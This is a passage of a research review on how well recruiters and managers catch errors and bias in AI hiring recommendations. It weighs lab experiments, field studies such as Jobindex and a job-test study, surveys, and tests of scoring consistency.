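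Dell'Acqua found that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. Compared with similarly experienced recruiters without AI, their share of correct decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher with the 75% AI, 1.0 higher with the 85% AI and 10.9 higher with the perfect one. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4, 2.5 and 16.8 points. Dell'Acqua explains that experienced recruiters think for themselves more, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right.

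But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis counted as less experienced, and they were spread over four groups. Each of these differences between more and less experienced recruiters could be due to chance. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's French experiment found weak evidence of the opposite, that experienced recruiters were more likely to follow an algorithm's wrong advice.

Buying less accurate software to keep recruiters alert would therefore not be worthwhile. In this experiment, the employer would have given up 10 points of AI accuracy and paid for about 60% more reading time, for a one-point gain that may not be real.

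### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who must record a decision before seeing the AI recommendation can't use it as a shortcut, and it can't influence how they read the file. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with simulated criminal cases. In one experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, some more clearly than others. A supposed AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Half of the participants saw its assessment before judging and half saw it afterwards. The wrong assessment made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

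The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the software's assessment and then confirm or change it. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the software 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

Two older experiments suggest that people review AI advice more carefully when they make their own judgment first. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier substitutes for food were less likely to follow wrong AI advice if they had decided first, although some still followed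 it.

The evidence from hiring is about how reviewers feel. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a personnel selection study in which people who saw an automated ranking before the applicants' details were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their abilities than people who saw it afterwards. This doesn't show that the first group chose worse candidates.

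Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation also gives an employer better records. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with paid workers, recorded a first choice before showing the AI's because agreement alone doesn't show whether a worker followed the AI or reached the same answer independently. This record would help an employer distinguish rubber-stamping from considered agreement. However, workers who know their employer can see every change of mind may worry about how it looks.

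The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 seconds on each application without AI, and at that pace 2,000 applications take about 11 hours. An employer that bought AI to avoid this reading could ask for a first judgement on only a random sample, but reviewers would then lack this protection in the other cases. Judging first may also make people reject good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer differed from correct AI advice mostly kept their own answer.

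### When explanations help

An explanation can show a reviewer that the software has overlooked a licence or misread a job title, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared explanations in an online lending task. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% of the time with one based on the features the AI had used, and 70.9% of the time when the explanation was a predicted outcome.

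In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes an experiment at the fashion company Tapestry that found the opposite problem. Employees deciding which products to send to which stores received recommendations from either a simple formula based on three weeks of sales or a more complex machine learning model. They overruled the simple formula more often because they thought they understood it and could see where it had gone wrong. Where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple one more often led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Employees trusted the complex model partly because it was opaque and partly because they knew colleagues had helped develop it.

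Explanations can thus raise or lower people's agreement with AI recommendations without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that explanations did not significantly change the overall performance of people working with AI.

Explanations should be most useful when they point to something the reviewer can quickly check, such as the line in a resume that led to a low score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, calls for randomized experiments comparing reviewers who work alone, reviewers who see only an AI prediction and reviewers who also see the evidence behind it. It recommends measuring how often reviewers correct the AI and how serious the remaining errors are.

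### Pay can discourage reviewers from looking

Reviewers may also avoid an explanation that could make their decision harder. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked 2,512 participants recruited online to act as loan officers for a private US lender (sample details from Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). They considered pairs of unemployed people who had asked for real $10,000 loans. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could ask why, and the explanation could reveal whether race or gender had affected the rating. Some participants earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid.

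*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness auditing, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than participants with neutral pay.

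Participants with a financial reason to follow the AI were the least willing to look at its explanations. This gap nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so these participants weren't simply avoiding extra reading. Chan describes their behaviour as consistent with wilful ignorance. When participants learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, they were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was the most profitable.

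Recruiters whose bonuses depend on how long new hires stay or how much those hires sell could face the same temptation, though Chan tested lending, not hiring. An employer could remove the choice by always displaying the explanation, but would still have to tell recruiters what to do when equal treatment conflicts with their bonus.

A bonus for correct decisions may work better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found that people solving mazes with AI help relied less on the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Employers can't easily copy this because they rarely know which hiring decisions were correct. They can measure retention and sales, but paying for those results is closer to the bonus in Chan's experiment.

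People can also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't at stake. In another of Chan's experiments, an AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of the borrower's two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a rating based on the gap was now probably too harsh. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it went up by 23.7%. Recruiters often have similar background information about applicants, so they may need the same kind of guidance to see when an explanation is worth reading.

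### Warnings, training and responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues tested two sets of instructions in simulated hiring. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability, and the researchers had planted three errors in each task. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the software hadn't recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

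All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job | Own rating of decisions, 1 to 5 |
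|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages that participants opened for the first job and made them more confident in their decisions, but it didn't significantly improve their choices. The tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Even so, an employer shouldn't take reviewers' greater confidence after a warning as a sign that they are choosing better.

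Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much detail the dashboard's overview showed. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well.

Vicente and Matute found clearer benefits from warnings in a simulated medical task, in which participants diagnosed an invented disease from tissue samples. Participants were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. Warnings also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked without the AI. If recruiters repeat bias in the same way, biased software could affect their decisions even after the employer stops using it. But in one experiment, participants who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than those who had no AI.

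Seeing the software fail may make reviewers more careful than reading about its failures does. Kupfer and colleagues cite simulations of industrial control, including one from 2008, in which people who experienced errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. In a flight simulation, people who learned about automation bias and the need to check did better than people who were only prompted to check. Adding a second crew member didn't help. None of this training concerned bias between groups of applicants, and Wilson and colleagues' result with the implicit association test is only weak evidence on that.

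In other flight simulations, making people answerable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, the reminder made participants feel more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better. The researchers suggest that responsibility improves performance when people have to answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the result. This doesn't fit their experiment very well, because the participants expected questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a reminder adds little in a laboratory because everyone there expects to be evaluated.

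How an employer describes its software might also affect how closely managers check its output. In July 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group published an experiment with HR and finance managers, reported in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. According to MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. They believed the author was an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Who they believed the author was made no significant difference overall. But managers whose organisations already had AI "employees" checked less carefully when they believed the author was an AI team member. This result comes from one subgroup, and the managers were checking documents, not making decisions about people.

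### Time, caseload and planted errors

More time should help reviewers who would otherwise have to skim, but the hiring experiments don't show how much. Kupfer and colleagues gave all participants up to ten minutes per job, and Wilson and colleagues gave all participants four minutes per set of resumes. Kupfer and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the applicants' individual pages chose more of the right people. But those participants may have been more conscientious or better at the task, so a longer deadline might not have helped the others. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time, but this seemed to have little effect on their decisions.

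Kupfer and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the AI's recommendations to keep reviewers attentive, as long as someone points out the errors that reviewers miss. Their study used planted errors to measure performance, but did not test whether planting errors makes recruiters more careful. The industrial simulations suggest that it might.

An employer needs roughly 100 planted errors to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of errors reviewers catch. A recruiter who reviews 200 files a day, two of them planted, would take 50 working days to see that many. A team of ten would take a week, but the estimate would apply only to the team as a whole. The employer also has to use invented applicants or remove the test files before anyone acts on them. Reviewers who always catch a missing licence may still overlook a bias that shows up only across many applicants.

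### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by the evidence that they improve decisions, not just effort.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | Less harm from wrong advice in several experiments, none of them on hiring accuracy | A full reading of every file, and perhaps more rejection of good advice |
| Warn reviewers about errors and let them see the AI fail | Fewer errors in a medical simulation, but only more checking in hiring | Training time and slower reviews |
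| Avoid bonuses that reward following the AI | One large lending experiment, which measured mainly whether people looked at explanations | Possibly less attention to results the employer wants |
| Make reviewers answer for decisions | Helped in flight simulations, but not in simulated hiring | Time spent justifying decisions, and perhaps fewer overrides |
| Add explanations | Mixed results, with no significant effect on average | Reading time, and misplaced trust or overrides |
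| Use less accurate AI | More effort from professional recruiters, but no clear gain in correct decisions | Less accurate recommendations and about 60% more reading time |
| Plant known errors | Indirect support from industrial simulations | Time spent preparing and reviewing test files |
| Allow more time per file | Only a correlation in simulated hiring | More staff hours |

Planted errors rank low as a way to make reviewers careful, but they can be used to test the other measures. For example, an employer could have half of its recruiters judge cases before seeing the recommendation, give all of them the same test files, and compare how many wrong and right recommendations each group overrides.

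## Real hiring data: what happened when recruiters and managers departed from the system

Two large studies of real hiring measured different outcomes of human judgement, so their contrasting results can both be true. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters contacted women and men at more similar rates than the company's software would have. At 15 firms that hire service workers, managers who more often went against a job test hired people who left sooner.

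### Jobindex recruiters and the AI list

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters completed from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, the software listed 100 candidates. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695.

The search results hide candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names where it was missing. This worked for 94.5% of people and was rarely wrong. The overall patterns were the same among people who had stated their gender.

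The table shows women's selection rate divided by men's, so 1 means equal rates. To calculate the ratio for the software alone, Kaya and Bogers took as many candidates from the top of each vacancy's list as the recruiter actually contacted for that vacancy.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
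| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

If the software picked 100 out of every 10,000 men, it picked about 70 out of every 10,000 women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned this from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Recruiters also favoured men, but less so. (The paper's text gives the difference between using and skipping the list as 0.063, but the averages in its table give 0.041.)

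The clearest evidence about review comes from the vacancies where recruiters used the list. The ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the improvement. By choosing among the AI's candidates, recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the software's selections and equal rates.

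Searching beyond the list contributed more. The published ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people these recruiters contacted came from the list, so the overall figure of 0.854 mostly reflects their own searches. A recruiter who can only approve or reject the software's candidates could not do these searches.

The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. When they skipped the list, it was 0.687 for the people who appeared in their search results, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think more careful assessment makes selection fairer, but they didn't measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate. Another possible explanation is that keyword searches return many men who don't suit the job, so removing them raises the ratio even if the recruiter never thinks about fairness.

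### Why the list itself may not have helped

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". They believe that looking at the recommendations first improves later searches, although they can't say how. The data don't establish this, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations. They may have used them more for jobs where it was easier to find suitable women.

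The AI's own lists suggest that the vacancies where recruiters used the list differed from those where they skipped it. The software produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. Looking at a list can't change who is on it, so this gap of about 0.03 must come from differences between the vacancies or the available candidates. For the full lists of 100, the gap is nearly 0.05. The difference of 0.041 between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it could therefore be mostly or entirely due to which vacancies they used it for.

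The high ratio of 0.876 for later searches has a further explanation. A recruiter who has already contacted several well-matched men from the list has fewer suitable men left to find, so a later search can turn up proportionally more women even if the recruiter searches in the same way.

The main ratios also compare everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, whose CVs on the site are 81% men's, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated equally qualified men and women alike.

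However, the mix of occupations can't be the whole explanation. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within 87 job categories, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of them. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs. Among executives and board members, where men have 75% of the CVs, it was 1.39. An average can hide such differences. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public-employment system, where overall parity hid disparities by age, salary and combinations of characteristics.

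Kaya and Bogers found that differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so retraining or replacing a few of them would probably change little. Over the 27 months, the ratio rose for vacancies where recruiters used the list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the software's top candidates also became more equal, although Jobindex never retrained it, so a change in who had a CV online may be part of the reason.

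Jobindex knows only how candidates responded, so it can't tell whether more equal contact rates led employers to hire better people. About 15% of candidates responded positively, 14% negatively and 71% not at all. Vacancies with a higher ratio of women to men had very slightly more positive responses, so there is no sign that contacting more women meant contacting people less interested in the job. Only Kaya, who works at Jobindex, had access to the data, so people outside the company can't easily check the results.

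### Managers who went against a job test

The main evidence against letting reviewers freely overrule a system comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018). The study covered 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test of technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to job situations. An algorithm converted each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. The firms encouraged HR managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

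The firms cared about how long people stayed, because they paid for several weeks of training and half of new workers left within about 99 days. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those with green test ratings had stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow ratings, who had stayed 18 days longer than those with red ratings. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect. The test lengthened employment by about 25%, even though managers could ignore the ratings.

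To measure how often managers went against the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted each pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and passed over the higher-rated one. They divided this by the largest possible number of such pairs, since a manager with only green applicants can't go against the test. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The maximum is 19, which would come from hiring both reds and one yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. The average exception rate in the study was 22%.

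The researchers compared 445 managers, taking account of location, time and their applicants' ratings. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, or roughly a week less for a typical worker. The test lengthened employment by about 26% at locations where managers went against it at an average rate, but by only about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation above the average.

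Nobody randomly assigned managers to follow or ignore the test, so Hoffman and colleagues had to rule out other explanations. For example, a manager might have hired a yellow applicant because that month's greens were unusually weak. To check this, they compared applicants whom managers had passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

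The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, which might have been a reason to accept people who stayed for less time. This finding is based on output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of the people hired.

Another weakness is that the researchers had no data on job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the data would wrongly show an exception. The results were similar when the analysis included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. But a manager whose best applicants often took other jobs could still look like one who ignored the test.

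Managers who made more exceptions got worse results on average, but this doesn't mean that a firm should forbid them all, since some may have been good decisions. The comparison with hiring before the test also favours human review, because managers who could overrule the test hired workers who stayed longer than those hired without it. As in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people can do better with a recommendation than without one and still overrule it too often.

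These managers were also poorly placed to correct the test. They generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The jobs involved one simple task and no teamwork, and a manager's impressions might be more useful in hiring for complex jobs. The test was also much simpler than current AI, though this probably made it easier for managers to improve on.

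The study doesn't compare how managers' exceptions affected women and men or different racial groups. A manager who hired more people from a disadvantaged group might have made selection rates more equal but would still count as doing worse if those hires left sooner.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Cowgill in which a machine learning resume screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did. The screener also selected more people with nontraditional backgrounds for interviews.

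### Recruiters with information from AI interviews

Aka and colleagues ran two field experiments, first published under the title *Better Together*, at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. The AI interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asked follow-up questions and rated their skills in a report, which gave recruiters new information. Recruiters then chose finalists. A hiring manager who didn't know how the finalists had been chosen interviewed them and passed or failed each one.

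In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the resume and its automatic score, either with or without the AI's report. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to one of more than 30 points. One recruiter may have assessed as many as 266 applicants, so the result could also depend on the skill of a few recruiters.

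In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to either the usual process or one that began with an AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. In the AI interview group, 19 finalists (54%) passed, compared with 12 (34%) in the other. This gap of 20 percentage points is a difference of only seven people, so it could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the finalists, the researchers estimated a gap of 26 percentage points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

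Recruiters made the shortlist in every group, so both experiments test the value of the AI's information, not what the recruiters added. Measuring that would have required another group in which the AI chose the finalists. Recruiters who saw the report clearly used it. About 48% of their finalists had at least a middling rating on every skill, compared with 23% of the finalists chosen without it. But they put forward many people with lower ratings, and nobody knows whether the AI's top-rated applicants would have done better.

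The second experiment also shows that screening can develop even when the rules don't require it. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters received the applications of the other 19,133 people and were free to choose them, but in practice didn't consider them.

The interview moved much of the work from recruiters to applicants. The researchers estimate that recruiters would save about 78 hours, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours on interviews, or 53 hours for each hour saved. They don't report whether the finalists included a similar share of women and men, but women were slightly more likely than men to drop out.

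*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that randomized whether a human or an AI voice agent interviewed applicants, though some applicants could choose between the two. They were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and decided whom to hire.

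Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reproduces an earlier abstract, reports that 18% more started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity. They attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more information relevant to hiring.

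The experiment doesn't show much about how well the recruiters reviewed that information, because they made the decision whether a person or AI had asked the questions. When given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer, which suggests that applicants can accept AI in one part of the process while a person decides. This is consistent with job seekers' strong preference for a human decision in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because these applicants got a human decision either way. In a survey, applicants interviewed by AI were half as likely to report gender discrimination, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works. This measures perceived fairness, not how often women and men got offers.

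### AI scores and the gap between women and men

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, studied both how applicants behaved and how people judged them. They advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited 726 applicants to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some applicants, chosen at random, that AI would evaluate their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

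When applicants expected AI to evaluate them, the share of women who completed the interview rose from 52% to 69%, while the share of men fell from 60% to 48%. These applicants were deciding whether to continue with a real application, whereas most experiments on acceptance ask people to imagine a hiring process. In a separate survey, women working in technology were more likely to expect bias from a human evaluator than from AI. Expecting a human evaluator may have led many women to drop out.

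In a second experiment, 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, rated some of these applicants from 0 to 100. The researchers told them, truthfully, that their ratings would help decide who advanced. Each evaluator rated two women and two men, and the researchers randomly varied whether the evaluator saw first names, first names and an AI score, or neither.

| Information shown | Average rating of men minus women |
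|---|---|
| First name | 2.9 points |
| First name and AI score | 1.1 points, possibly by chance |
| Neither | 0.2 points, possibly by chance |

The gap appeared only when evaluators saw names without an AI score, so it seems to come from knowing the applicants' gender. The AI's scores averaged 30 for men and 32 for women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 8% of the evaluators' ratings were within five points of the AI score, so they weren't simply copying it. But their average rating fell from 73 to 56 when they saw the AI's low scores.

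The average gender gap in ratings was smaller when evaluators saw AI scores, but the reduction could easily be due to chance. Avery and colleagues' conclusion that the AI scores closed the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The reduction was clearer among the highest ratings, which matter most for who gets an interview. The gap also shrank most among evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men when they didn't see AI scores and about half a point lower when they did.

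Here the researchers randomized the information given to the evaluators, who made the judgement. The result therefore shows that an AI without a gender gap may reduce its users' bias, but not whether those users would correct an AI that favoured men. In the laboratory experiments, reviewers mostly failed to correct biased recommendations, so the same willingness to be influenced could do harm if the AI were biased. Hiding names also removed the gap, without any AI.

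*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assessed the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also predicted the applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their view of an applicant's first answer seemed to influence how they scored the others.

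The recruiters didn't see the AI's scores, so this wasn't a test of human review, but it gives an employer reason to doubt that overrides by similar recruiters would improve such a tool's shortlist. However, the tool's recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by more than half compared with having no interview, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete them. An employer can therefore still end up with fewer women even if the tool scores women more highly.

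### What field data and laboratory tasks can each show

Real hiring includes choices that most laboratory tasks leave out. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had to pick from five resumes, whereas Jobindex recruiters could search a database and seem to have found most of their candidates that way. Applicants can also give up, which may change the mix of candidates before a reviewer sees anyone. With field data, researchers can track new employees for months and find patterns across thousands of vacancies that no recruiter could notice in one list.

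In laboratory tasks, researchers know which recommendations are wrong. They can make the AI favour one group, or recommend a candidate who lacks an essential qualification, and count how often reviewers override it. An employer can't ethically do this with real applicants, and usually learns nothing about the people it rejects. None of these field studies could therefore calculate what share of wrong recommendations reviewers corrected, or how many correct ones they overrode. Hoffman and colleagues came closest by following people whom managers had first passed over, but only those the same firm later hired.

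The field experiments also didn't randomize the review itself. An employer could randomize it by letting the AI choose finalists from one random group of applicants and letting recruiters with the same AI information choose from another. A hiring manager who didn't know which group each finalist came from could then interview them all, as in Aka and colleagues' experiments. The results would show whether recruiters' overrides led to stronger finalists and whether they made selection rates more or less equal. To learn about wrongful rejections, the employer would also have to interview some randomly chosen applicants whom both the AI and the recruiters had turned down.

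## Surveys, interviews and reported cases: how review is carried out in workplaces

Surveys show little about how often managers override AI recommendations at work. Interviews and company records are more informative. Recruiters depart from the software's suggestions, but usually in a hurry and sometimes for reasons that could introduce bias. In one case at Amazon, a manager discussed the software's figures with the worker and excused part of the idle time it had counted, but still issued a written warning.

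### What employers and managers report

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources employees, gives the most direct figures on rejection without review. Of the respondents, 65% said that AI automatically rejects some applicants before a person sees them, 14% said that it rejects more than half, and 5% said that it rejects nobody.

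These figures are weak evidence. MyPerfectResume sells a tool for writing resumes, so it benefits when job seekers worry about getting past software. In SHRM's December 2025 survey, only 27% of HR professionals reported any use of AI in recruiting, so the two surveys must have covered very different employers or defined "AI" differently. Some of MyPerfectResume's results are also hard to reconcile with each other, since only 52% of respondents said they use AI for workforce planning, including restructuring, yet only 26% said they don't use it in layoff decisions.

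Almost half of the respondents (47%) said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced, while 7% said this never happens. Recruiters who don't see the rejected applications can only guess whether this happened, so these answers reflect what recruiters suspect more than how often AI wrongly rejects candidates.

Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers by a company that sells hiring software, found that only 41% of hiring teams fully trust AI. The other teams may not check it carefully, though. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment, recruiters trusted an algorithm less than a human expert but followed more of its mistakes.

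The OECD survey of managers in six countries is better evidence, since the organisation has no hiring product to sell. About 60% of managers said that algorithmic management had improved their decisions, citing more information, faster decisions and greater autonomy. But managers seldom find out whether a decision was right, so their answers may reflect confidence more than accuracy. Among managers who use the tools, 27% said that people can't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A manager who can't follow the logic can still reject a warning that conflicts with what they know about a worker, but can't tell where the software went wrong.

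Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits or a complaints channel. None of the listed safeguards measures whether managers correct wrong recommendations, and neither the OECD's summary nor MyPerfectResume's report shows how often managers override the AI. Even if managers had estimated this, their estimates might not be reliable, because in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals who said they relied more on the AI were no more likely to follow it.

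### Why recruiters depart from recommendations

Recruiters often override software because they think they have information that it lacks. Fernandez Cruz (2024) studied recruiters who use AI to find candidates. The software searched for explicit criteria, such as technical skills, education and work experience. Recruiters departed from some of its recommendations based on their knowledge of the job and on visual and written cues in the candidates' materials. They also judged whether a candidate would fit the company's culture.

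Some of this information could correct the software's errors. A recruiter may know that a team needs someone who can explain technical problems to customers, even though the job advertisement doesn't mention it. But "cultural fit" can also mean similarity to the people already there, and a photo can reveal race, age or sex. The recruiters in Fernandez Cruz's study cited their expertise to justify departing from the software's recommendations, but that doesn't show that their choices were better or fairer.

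Recruiters also had to satisfy the hiring managers they worked for, who wanted both speed and quality. Overriding the software can therefore take extra time and perhaps lead to an argument with a manager who wonders why its top candidate is missing. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes similar pressure, based on a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. Participants said that recruiters make all their decisions with little time and have limited resources for detailed reviews.

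The workshop participants also said that hiring criteria keep changing as recruiters go back to the business to clarify what it wants and as they talk to candidates. This makes overrides harder to interpret. If a manager drops the requirement for a degree after the software has ranked the applicants, a recruiter who picks someone without one is applying the revised criteria, not correcting an error in the software.

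The researchers showed participants a prototype with separate lists for candidates the software ranked highly and those about whom it was very uncertain. One participant warned that recruiters might blame the candidate for the software's uncertainty. Recruiters could then reject someone because of a label meant to prompt a closer look.

How managers respond to software can also undo its intended benefits. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) used employment records and job applications to compare traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers. The company had wanted more diversity, but diversity fell after it introduced the algorithms. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to an unintended interaction between managers and algorithms, rather than to bias in the algorithms.

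"Meta-algorithmic judgment" refers to the way managers judge and respond to an algorithm's output. *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection* (Roumbanis, 2025) draws on interviews with 24 expert recruiters and describes an exponential increase in such judgments. The Swedish result contrasts with the one at Jobindex, where recruiters who chose from the software's list made contact rates for women and men more equal. The Swedish study compares hiring during a transition, so other changes at the company could have contributed to its result. Still, an employer can't assume that managers will improve diversity just because they make the final decision.

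### What a score leaves a reviewer to check

A reviewer who sees only one score for each applicant can't tell how much that score would vary if the software scored the same CV again. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, describes tests for this variation on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. In January and February, the group's researchers created ten identical listings for each of two jobs, legal officer and technologist, then submitted the same CV to all ten listings for each job.

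| Test | Results for identical applications |
|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer CV | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist CV | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, scripted video interview for legal officer | 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10 |
| Manatal, technologist CV | 28% in eight of ten cases, different scores in the other two |

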